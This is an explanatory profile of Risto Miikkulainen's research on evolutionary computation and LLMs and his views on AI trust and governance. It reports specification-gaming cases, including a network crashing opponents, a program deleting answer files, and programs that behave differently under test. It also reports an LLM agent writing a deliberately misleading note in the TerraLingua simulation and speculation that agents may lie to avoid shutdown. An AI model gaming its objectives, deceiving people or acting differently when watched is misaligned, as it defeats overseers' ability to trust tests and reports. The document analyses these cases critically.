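The highest of 111 noisy scores is usually partly due to chance, so the researchers ran a separate A/B test with about 6,500 visits. The gain in that test was 43.5 percent, close to the original estimate. The site's designers, who called Ascend "the ugly widget generator", would not have chosen the winning pages' bright backgrounds. The test compared the evolved page only with the old one, so it does not show how much of the gain a simpler search could have achieved.

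Miikkulainen's *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) reports typical improvements of 10 to 200 percent across hundreds of web interfaces. Customers were often the main obstacle. Designers used to A/B testing offered too few choices and stopped as soon as they saw a gain, according to Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues in *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (2017). Ascend won a bronze medal at the 2017 Humies, an annual competition for computer-generated results that rival human work, and a Deployed Application Award at a 2018 conference on applied AI.

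### Evolving decisions against a predictor

Miikkulainen and his colleagues use evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription (ESP) for decisions where the options can't all be tried in the real world. A government, for example, can't enact 2,000 lockdowns to see which works best. This ESP is a different method from Gomez's Enforced Subpopulations, which has the same initials.

ESP uses two models, a predictor and a prescriptor. The predictor learns from past records, each containing a situation, the action somebody took and the outcome. Ordinary training works for it because the records include the outcomes it has to predict. The prescriptor is a neural network that takes in a situation and proposes an action. No record contains the best possible action, so the prescriptor has to evolve instead. Each candidate prescriptor proposes actions for many situations, and the predictor's estimates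 of the outcomes determine the candidate's fitness.

In the group's COVID-19 system, the situation was a region's recent infections and current restrictions, and the action was a new set of restrictions, such as closing schools or workplaces. The predictor estimated the resulting infections, the prescriptor chose the next restrictions based on that estimate, and the two alternated through a simulated period. A prescriptor could therefore learn when to tighten or relax restrictions.

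Fewer infections usually require costlier restrictions, so there is no single best policy. Suppose policy A is predicted to lead to 1,000 cases at a cost of 10, B to 600 at a cost of 15, and C to 1,100 at a cost of 12. C is worse than A on both counts, so it is ruled out. Researchers call the remaining policies, A and B, the Pareto front, and the people in charge choose between them.

The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge of 2020–2021 opened the same problem to outside teams, with Miikkulainen as technical lead. In the contest, 102 teams from 23 countries submitted 169 prescriptors. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top two teams received $250,000 each and that several entrants were consulting with local governments.

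The entries included statistical models, machine-learning models and hand-written rules of thumb, and there is no obvious way to cross a hand-written rule with a statistical model. RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI), which Meyerson and colleagues built after the contest, first distills every entry into a neural network that imitates its decisions. With all 169 in the same form, evolution can recombine and refine them.

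The researchers reported in their Humies submission that RHEA's policies outperformed each of the 169 entries and also their combined Pareto front. Even picking the best entry at every level of cost would have given a worse set of options. Cognizant (2025) described how some entries that had done poorly on their own supplied important parts of the final policies, so choosing only a winner would have wasted them. RHEA won the Humies gold award in July 2025. Because it started from everyone else's work, its success is better evidence for combining expertise than for replacing experts.

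These policies never went into force, so the number of infections they would have prevented is only a predictor's estimate. An ESP recommendation can be no better than its predictor, and evolution tends to amplify the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor underestimates infections under some unusual combination of restrictions, that combination gets a high score and spreads through the population of candidate policies. Running evolution for more generations only fits the policies more closely to the same error.

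Pandemic records are also hard to learn from. Governments often closed schools, shops and offices at the same time, when infections were already rising, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one measure. Researchers cannot check a pandemic policy with an A/B test in a few days, as Ascend's researchers could with a winning page.

ESP is easier to trust where decisions recur often and their results are known soon. For example, an ESP entry came second in a 2025 competition on chlorinating drinking water. A paper on the method won a best-paper award in 2020 at GECCO, the main conference on evolutionary computation. A study that used ESP for land-use planning won an award at a climate workshop in 2023.

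### A million steps without an error

An LLM that gets 99 percent of its steps right will probably fail within the first 100 steps of a task where every step has to be right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

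The shortest solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading reasoning models in 2025 usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as disks were added. Miikkulainen and his coauthors split the task into single moves. For each move, their system, MAKER, makes a fresh call to an LLM and supplies the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The LLM returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next call. Each call therefore avoids the long record of earlier moves that tends to make LLMs less reliable.

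MAKER then corrects errors by voting. It asks for the same move several times until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The chance of completing *s* steps without an error is *P*ˢ. If the LLM errs once in 1,000 answers, roughly what the researchers found for short answers, the formula gives the following:

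| Required lead (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35 percent |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9 percent |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If an LLM reliably makes the same mistake in some position, extra votes will confirm it. MAKER therefore discards answers that are unusually long or in the wrong format, since both are often signs that the LLM's reasoning has gone wrong. An earlier version that repaired badly formatted answers had more steps in which the first two votes were both wrong.

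The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, though one step took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They chose the puzzle because it can be any length and every move has a known correct answer.

Those features make it hard to say how far the result applies to other tasks. Every prompt contained a strategy that works, the complete position could be described in a few lines, and two answers agreed only if they matched exactly. Someone investigating a software fault has none of this at the start, because each finding determines what to do next. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which includes working out the steps and which they leave to future work.

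They have started by having some agents split a problem in two and others vote on the proposed splits. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication also breaks down neatly into smaller multiplications and additions. For a task with unknown steps, the approach needs an LLM that proposes a good next step more often than any particular bad one, and the Hanoi experiment gives no evidence about whether LLMs can do this.

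### Fine-tuning language models without backpropagation

MAKER doesn't change the LLM's weights, but another project at the lab uses a form of evolution to change all of them. Fine-tuning adapts a trained LLM to a particular task, often through reinforcement learning. The LLM writes answers, a program scores them, and backpropagation makes the better ones more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question.

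Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies instead. They make *N* copies of the model and add small random changes to all the weights of each copy. Each copy does the task and gets a score. If θ stands for the model's weights, εₙ for the random changes in copy *n*, and *Z*ₙ for that copy's score relative to the average, the update is

θ′ = θ + (α/*N*) Σₙ *Z*ₙ εₙ

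where α sets the size of the step. The model moves toward the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. There is no crossover, and after each round a single model remains. Because nothing passes backward through the network, the method needs much less memory than backpropagation.

This success is surprising because neuroevolution had worked poorly on large networks. Earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights, while Qiu and colleagues used only 30 for models with billions. They suggest that a trained LLM may need to change in only a few independent ways to learn a new task, so a rough estimate of how to change its weights is enough.

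Their main test was Countdown, in which the LLM has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat every version of reinforcement learning on all seven models, even though the researchers used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout and tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model. When they rewarded short answers in another test, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless they penalized it for straying from the original model, whereas evolution strategies did not. The two methods did about equally well on standard mathematics problems. The team presented *Evolution Strategies at Scale* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

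Other groups soon repeated the comparison. In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the original code for evolution strategies against a different implementation of GRPO, and GRPO won seven of eight comparisons. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution strategies ahead on all four of their tasks if they ran for long enough. The Countdown scores, in percent correct, show how much depends on the setup:

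| Study | Model | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen 3, 4 billion weights | 74.5 | 78.6 |

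On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both studies, while reinforcement learning scored two and a half times as high in the second. This suggests that reinforcement learning could have done better in the original comparison, at least on that model. Abdi and colleagues describe the gaps in their study as three or four points, which fits most of their results but not the 22-point gap on Llama.

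They also found that evolution strategies damaged the model's existing abilities. When a Qwen model was trained on Countdown with evolution strategies, its score on an unrelated common-sense test fell about 10 percent from its peak, but the score stayed stable under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in a row. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. However, its ability to follow instructions improved with evolution strategies and got slightly worse with GRPO.

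Their explanation is that most directions in which the weights can change have no effect on the task. Random changes in those directions don't affect the score, so they accumulate uncorrected. After *T* rounds with *N* copies, the squared distance a model with *d* weights has moved should be about α²*dT*/*N*. For their model of four billion weights, 100 rounds with 30 copies and α = 0.00075 give a distance of about 87. The researchers measured 87.28 after the first task, compared with 1.00 for GRPO.

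Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that drifting that far need not be harmful. They found that a small share of the larger changes accounts for the gain on the task, and that the model mostly keeps its other abilities with suitable settings. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting to small training sets, which is plausible, since both studies that reported forgetting trained on only 200 examples per task.

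Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO improved the LLM's first answer more, but evolution strategies made it more likely to get at least one right answer in 16 or 32 tries. After training on school mathematics, the LLM trained with GRPO did worse than the original at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons, apparently because GRPO had narrowed the range of solutions it would attempt. Repeated tries are more useful when a program can check the answers than when a user sees only one.

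By October 2026 the gap in first-answer accuracy between evolution strategies and GRPO was small. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, *DART-ES* (2026) reports average accuracy across five models of 72.07 percent for plain evolution strategies, 73.26 percent for GRPO, and 73.53 percent for a modified version of evolution strategies that concentrates on problems of useful difficulty. The modified version also took less time and memory than a GRPO setup that trained only a small set of added weights.

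## What he has said about trust, risk and the governance of AI

A method that learns from a score can raise the score in ways nobody wanted. In the fine-tuning tests, the researchers rewarded GRPO for short answers, and it sometimes produced short strings of nonsense. Miikkulainen has described such cases for years, mostly with admiration, and they also shape what he expects of AI systems that deal with people.

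### The player that crashed its opponents

In 1997, Miikkulainen's graduate AI class in Austin ended with a tournament of programs that played five-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe, on an unlimited board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was a network evolved with SANE, his group's method for evolving single neurons. It took the board as input and returned the coordinates of its next move. Its output units could give extremely large numbers, so it could pick a square very far from the pieces already on the board.

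Networks that did this right away often won. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Storing a square board a million squares on a side takes room for a trillion squares, far more than a student's computer could hold in 1997.

Miikkulainen told David Beyer in a 2016 interview that this was "a very creative way of winning". In the same interview he described a robot arm whose main motor his team had disabled by accident, which should have left the arm unable to turn toward its target. Evolution took five times longer than usual, but it found a controller that swung the arm away from the target and then back so hard that the momentum turned the whole robot. He said a machine learning system should do this, because a robot on Mars that loses a wheel still has to finish its mission.

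The arm did what its designers wanted in a way they had not thought of. The five-in-a-row network met its stated goal of winning matches, but without playing the game its designers had in mind. AI safety researchers use the term "specification gaming" when a system meets its stated goal in a way its designers did not want.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of such cases, and Miikkulainen is one of its many coauthors. It defines creativity as producing something both original and effective. By that definition the arm and the five-in-a-row player are equally creative, because a solution that scores well counts as effective even if it is useless to the person who designed the score.

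The collection has 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. In one, simulated creatures rewarded for speed grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk. In another, a program that was supposed to repair software deleted the files containing the correct answers, so the faulty test gave it and all competing programs perfect scores. In NERO, a video game from Miikkulainen's own group, a bug in the game engine let simulated soldiers learn to wiggle up walls that players had built for them to walk around.

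Lehman and colleagues connect their cases to AI safety. They present them as concrete examples of reward hacking, the same problem in systems trained on a reward, and advise researchers to look for loopholes as an adversary would and to supervise carefully wherever safety is at stake. In several of the cases where evolution exploited a loophole, the researchers noticed, corrected the score or the simulator, and ran evolution again. That works when failures do little harm and somebody is watching, and those conditions are much easier to arrange in a simulator than in a hospital.

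### Liars, cheaters and control

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, Miikkulainen brought up the same collection when Fridman asked whether AI agents could evolve a way to explain themselves to people. He thought they could, if people rewarded communication that helped both sides reach a common goal. But he also thought it quite likely that the agents would learn to lie, perhaps to make people feel good or to avoid being turned off. He said people would have to understand the agents' internal representations much better to be sure an explanation was accurate.

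Miikkulainen had seen something like deception in his own group's work. Kenneth Stanley had evolved two simulated robots that competed for food, which gave them the energy to win a collision. One robot moved toward two distant pieces of food, and its rival went to get them. The rival used up its energy on the trip, while the first robot took the last piece, which was close by. No one had programmed the trick or rewarded deception as such, and Miikkulainen pointed out that words like "faked" made the robot sound human.

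His other example was hyenas. About 30 of them can drive lions from a kill if they attack together, but some hang back and join in only when there is meat to eat. His group used simulations to measure how many of these cheaters a clan could have before cooperation broke down, and found that it could tolerate a few. Similarly, he expected that among AI systems that learn on their own, the really successful ones would be honest, because trust lets agents achieve more together, while a minority would bend the rules.

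He saw some value in the cheaters. Some simulated hyenas ran straight at the lions and died, but some of their descendants were fast and stopped in time, and these eventually formed the mob. Human societies have also dropped rules that people once considered proper.

This argument depends on each cheater doing limited harm. A hyena that hangs back deprives the others of some meat, whereas one AI system with access to a power grid could do great damage alone. The argument also depends on cheaters being a minority. If a company deploys millions of copies of one model, a flaw in the model is in all of them. Fridman raised the case of identical copies and suggested that variety would be better. Miikkulainen agreed but added that some diversity can be destructive.

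Miikkulainen was fairly relaxed about whether people could control AI. He hoped that people would build AI at or above the human level, and he described AI as a tool, like cars or language. He said that an AI that became "an entity of its own" and did not care about people might be possible far in the future, but not in the foreseeable future. He therefore thought people would always be able to limit what AI can do. He also said that evolution has no goal but responds to the current situation, and that the challenge is to guide the resulting complexity so that it becomes useful.

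The weak step in the argument is the one from "we build it as a tool" to "we can limit it." The students in 1997 also built a tool for a class project, and they found out what it was doing only after it had won.

Miikkulainen's favorite surprise from that conversation shows human control working well. With the MIT Media Lab, his team evolved recipes for growing basil under artificial light, and required at least six hours of darkness a day because plants in nature have nights. When the researchers saw that every recipe quickly evolved to that limit, they decided to remove it. The basil then grew bigger and tastier with the lights on for 24 hours a day, which showed that the limit had been a human mistake.

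### A society of language models

Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin have since studied how LLM agents behave when they have to survive together. In *TerraLingua* (2026), they put 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. The same DeepSeek language model controls every agent, but each has its own personality scores for traits such as agreeableness and dominance. An agent starts with 50 units of energy, uses some at every step, and dies when it runs out or after 100 steps. It can eat, message nearby agents, give them energy or steal theirs, and produce offspring that inherit its personality with small random changes.

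Agents can also leave written notes, called artifacts, which other agents can read and rewrite after the author has died. Nobody gives the agents a task. After each run, a separate LLM reads the logs and labels what happened, without affecting the simulation.

The researchers compared eight setups, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps each. In the main setup, called Core, food was scarce and agents saw only the current step plus a short memo they had written to themselves. These are the averages for six of the setups:

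| Setup | Difference from Core | Steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | none | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Inert | agents cannot read existing notes | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| No Motivation | instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Long Memory | agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
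| Creative | instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.62 |

Agents told to be creative wrote notes and neglected to eat or reproduce, so their populations soon died out. In Core, agents built on one another's notes for much longer. The longest chains of notes, each derived from an earlier one, averaged 175 links in Core and 102 in Abundance.

Agents shared energy in every setup, while deception and killing were rare. One agent left a note warning that there was little food in the south, but wrote in its private reasoning, "I created FoodWarning1 to mislead others into thinking the south is sparse". Late in another example, notes appeared ordering everyone to report to a command hub and threatening those who refused. Other notes, written in response, were manifestos for freedom.

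Groups were most aggressive in the Abundance setup, where agents defended territory and took energy from those who entered it. The fair comparison is with Long Memory, which differs only in food supply. Fridman had guessed in 2021 that kindness does better when resources are not too scarce. This result suggests the opposite, though it is based on five runs per setup and an LLM's labels.

*TerraLingua* offers less evidence about Miikkulainen's prediction that honest agents will win. The researchers attribute much of the cooperation to the training that makes commercial LLMs agreeable, and the model's weights never change during a run. The agents were therefore inclined to cooperate from the first step and did not have to discover that cooperation benefits them. The false warning was also unusually easy to spot because the agent had written down its plan.

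### An AI that could do harm and chooses not to

Miikkulainen made his best-known statement on trust in *I'd Rather Trust an AI That Knows Its Power*, an AIM Research interview that Cognizant AI Lab dates to October 3, 2024. Developers fine-tune LLMs so that they never tell anyone, for example, how to build a bomb, and he did not think this would be good in the long term. He said he would much rather trust an AI that can do such a thing, understands that it can, and chooses not to.

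He gave his reasons across several answers. A capable LLM needs nearly everything people have written as training data, so all such models start from the same record of human experience. (Knowledge of how to do harm presumably comes with it.) An AI aware of all its options can recognize which are dangerous and understand what would follow from them. People then have to instill their values in it, which he called a challenge, and the AI can act on those values because it understands them. He also thought AI could often be more objective than people, who have their own agendas and limited information.

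This argument has some merit. People would not feel safer with a pharmacist who had never learned which doses are lethal. A list of forbidden answers also cannot cover every situation, but an AI that understood why those answers were forbidden might handle a new situation correctly.

It is difficult to find out whether an AI has made that choice. One of the cases Lehman and colleagues collected is an experiment by Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the inputs used in the test and stop copying when they received them.

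Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterward. He solved the problem only by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and removing the fast programs there.

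These programs had no intentions, and selection alone made them behave well under test and differently elsewhere. An AI with good values could give the same answers as one that has only learned to pass the test. In 2021, Miikkulainen himself said that people would need to understand an AI's internal representations to know whether it meant what it said. That understanding is even more important to his 2024 argument, which relies on the AI's judgment, whereas his earlier argument relied on people's ability to limit the AI.

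The difference between preventing and choosing is also smaller than it sounds. Fine-tuning an LLM to refuse a request does not necessarily erase what it knows, and instilling values would also require training. Both depend on whether the training holds in situations the developers did not foresee. Limits on what an AI can access would still help if its values turned out to be wrong, just as pharmacies lock the drug cabinet even though they hire trustworthy people.

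Keep The Future Human, an essay on AI policy, takes the opposite approach, arguing that humanity can get almost everything it wants from "Tool AI", controllable systems for human use, without building artificial general intelligence that might become an uncontrollable rival. Miikkulainen's 2021 description of AI as a tool is close to this. In 2024, however, he recalled that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had made him want to build a machine that could be a companion and an equal, but without HAL's breakdown. People would have to be able to trust such a machine, whereas they can control a tool without considering its values.

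### Open models and regulation

Miikkulainen is optimistic about AI. According to UT Austin's *One Year After Chat GPT-4, Risto Miikkulainen Reflects* (2024), he wrote an article for *AI Magazine* urging people to embrace generative AI. He told AIM Research that responsible AI should promote equality as well as prevent bias, with agreed ways to measure benefits and harms.

His main proposal was to give scientists access to the code, the data and everything else about some leading models, so that they could look for bias and study whether the models understand right and wrong. Companies could keep other models closed. He said that research on models that were at the cutting edge five years ago could lead to the wrong conclusions, and that universities would also need shared computing power to run current ones.

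This partly fits his view of trust, since outside scientists can hardly check a model's values if they cannot examine it. But it also conflicts with that view, because if safety depends on what the model chooses, anyone who has an open model's weights can change those choices by training it further. Miikkulainen acknowledged that people could specialize a general model into a mathematics expert or "maybe even some bad actor".

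He supported some regulation of AI, with checks and metrics to ensure that those who deploy it know what effects and harms it can have, and he noted that companies had been asking for such rules themselves. He saw no need for the government to push researchers toward socially useful projects, because many were already doing them out of conviction. When the interviewer asked about scientists who had lost their jobs after raising concerns, he said that business interests and researchers' ideals sometimes conflict, and that sometimes people have to leave and sometimes the company changes its policy. He expected such conflicts to continue.

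Miikkulainen said the biggest challenge was getting government decision makers to understand the science and listen to it. He put some of the blame on AI projects. Many use United Nations data about whole countries and produce recommendations too general for a politician to follow, when they should reach the person irrigating the crops. His group's pandemic policies, which never went into force, had a similar problem turning recommendations into decisions.

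### Confidence scores and readable rules

Among the technical problems, Miikkulainen singled out trustworthiness. LLMs make things up, and he wanted them to estimate their own confidence and offer alternatives. He also pointed to systems in which one AI suggests a decision and another checks it for risks and biases before anyone acts.

His lab addresses the first problem with semantic density. Cognizant AI Lab's *Research update* (2025) describes it as a confidence score for each response that works with any existing LLM and with free-form answers. The LLM answers the same question several times, and the method compares the answers by meaning, giving more weight to those to which the LLM assigns a higher probability. An answer scores high if many probable answers mean much the same thing, and low if few do.

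Suppose someone asks an LLM for the capital of Australia and it generates several answers, most of them Canberra and one Sydney. "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" both score high because they agree despite the different wording, while Sydney scores low. A single score for the whole question would show only that the LLM was somewhat unsure, not which answer to doubt.

Like the voting in the million-step puzzle, this catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If the LLM has learned something false and repeats it every time, the false answer gets a high score.

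The lab also evolves sets of rules that people can read, as an alternative to neural networks. One rule might be to close schools if infections have doubled in a week. Cognizant AI Lab calls such AI "inherently trustworthy", and Cognizant makes a similar case for evolutionary AI in *Trustworthiness in AI*, a podcast with Miikkulainen and the data scientist Joydeep Ghosh. "Inherently" is too strong, because evolution can exploit a faulty score as easily with readable rules as with a neural network. But if a five-in-a-row player had a readable rule to open a million squares away, people could at least have seen it before the tournament.
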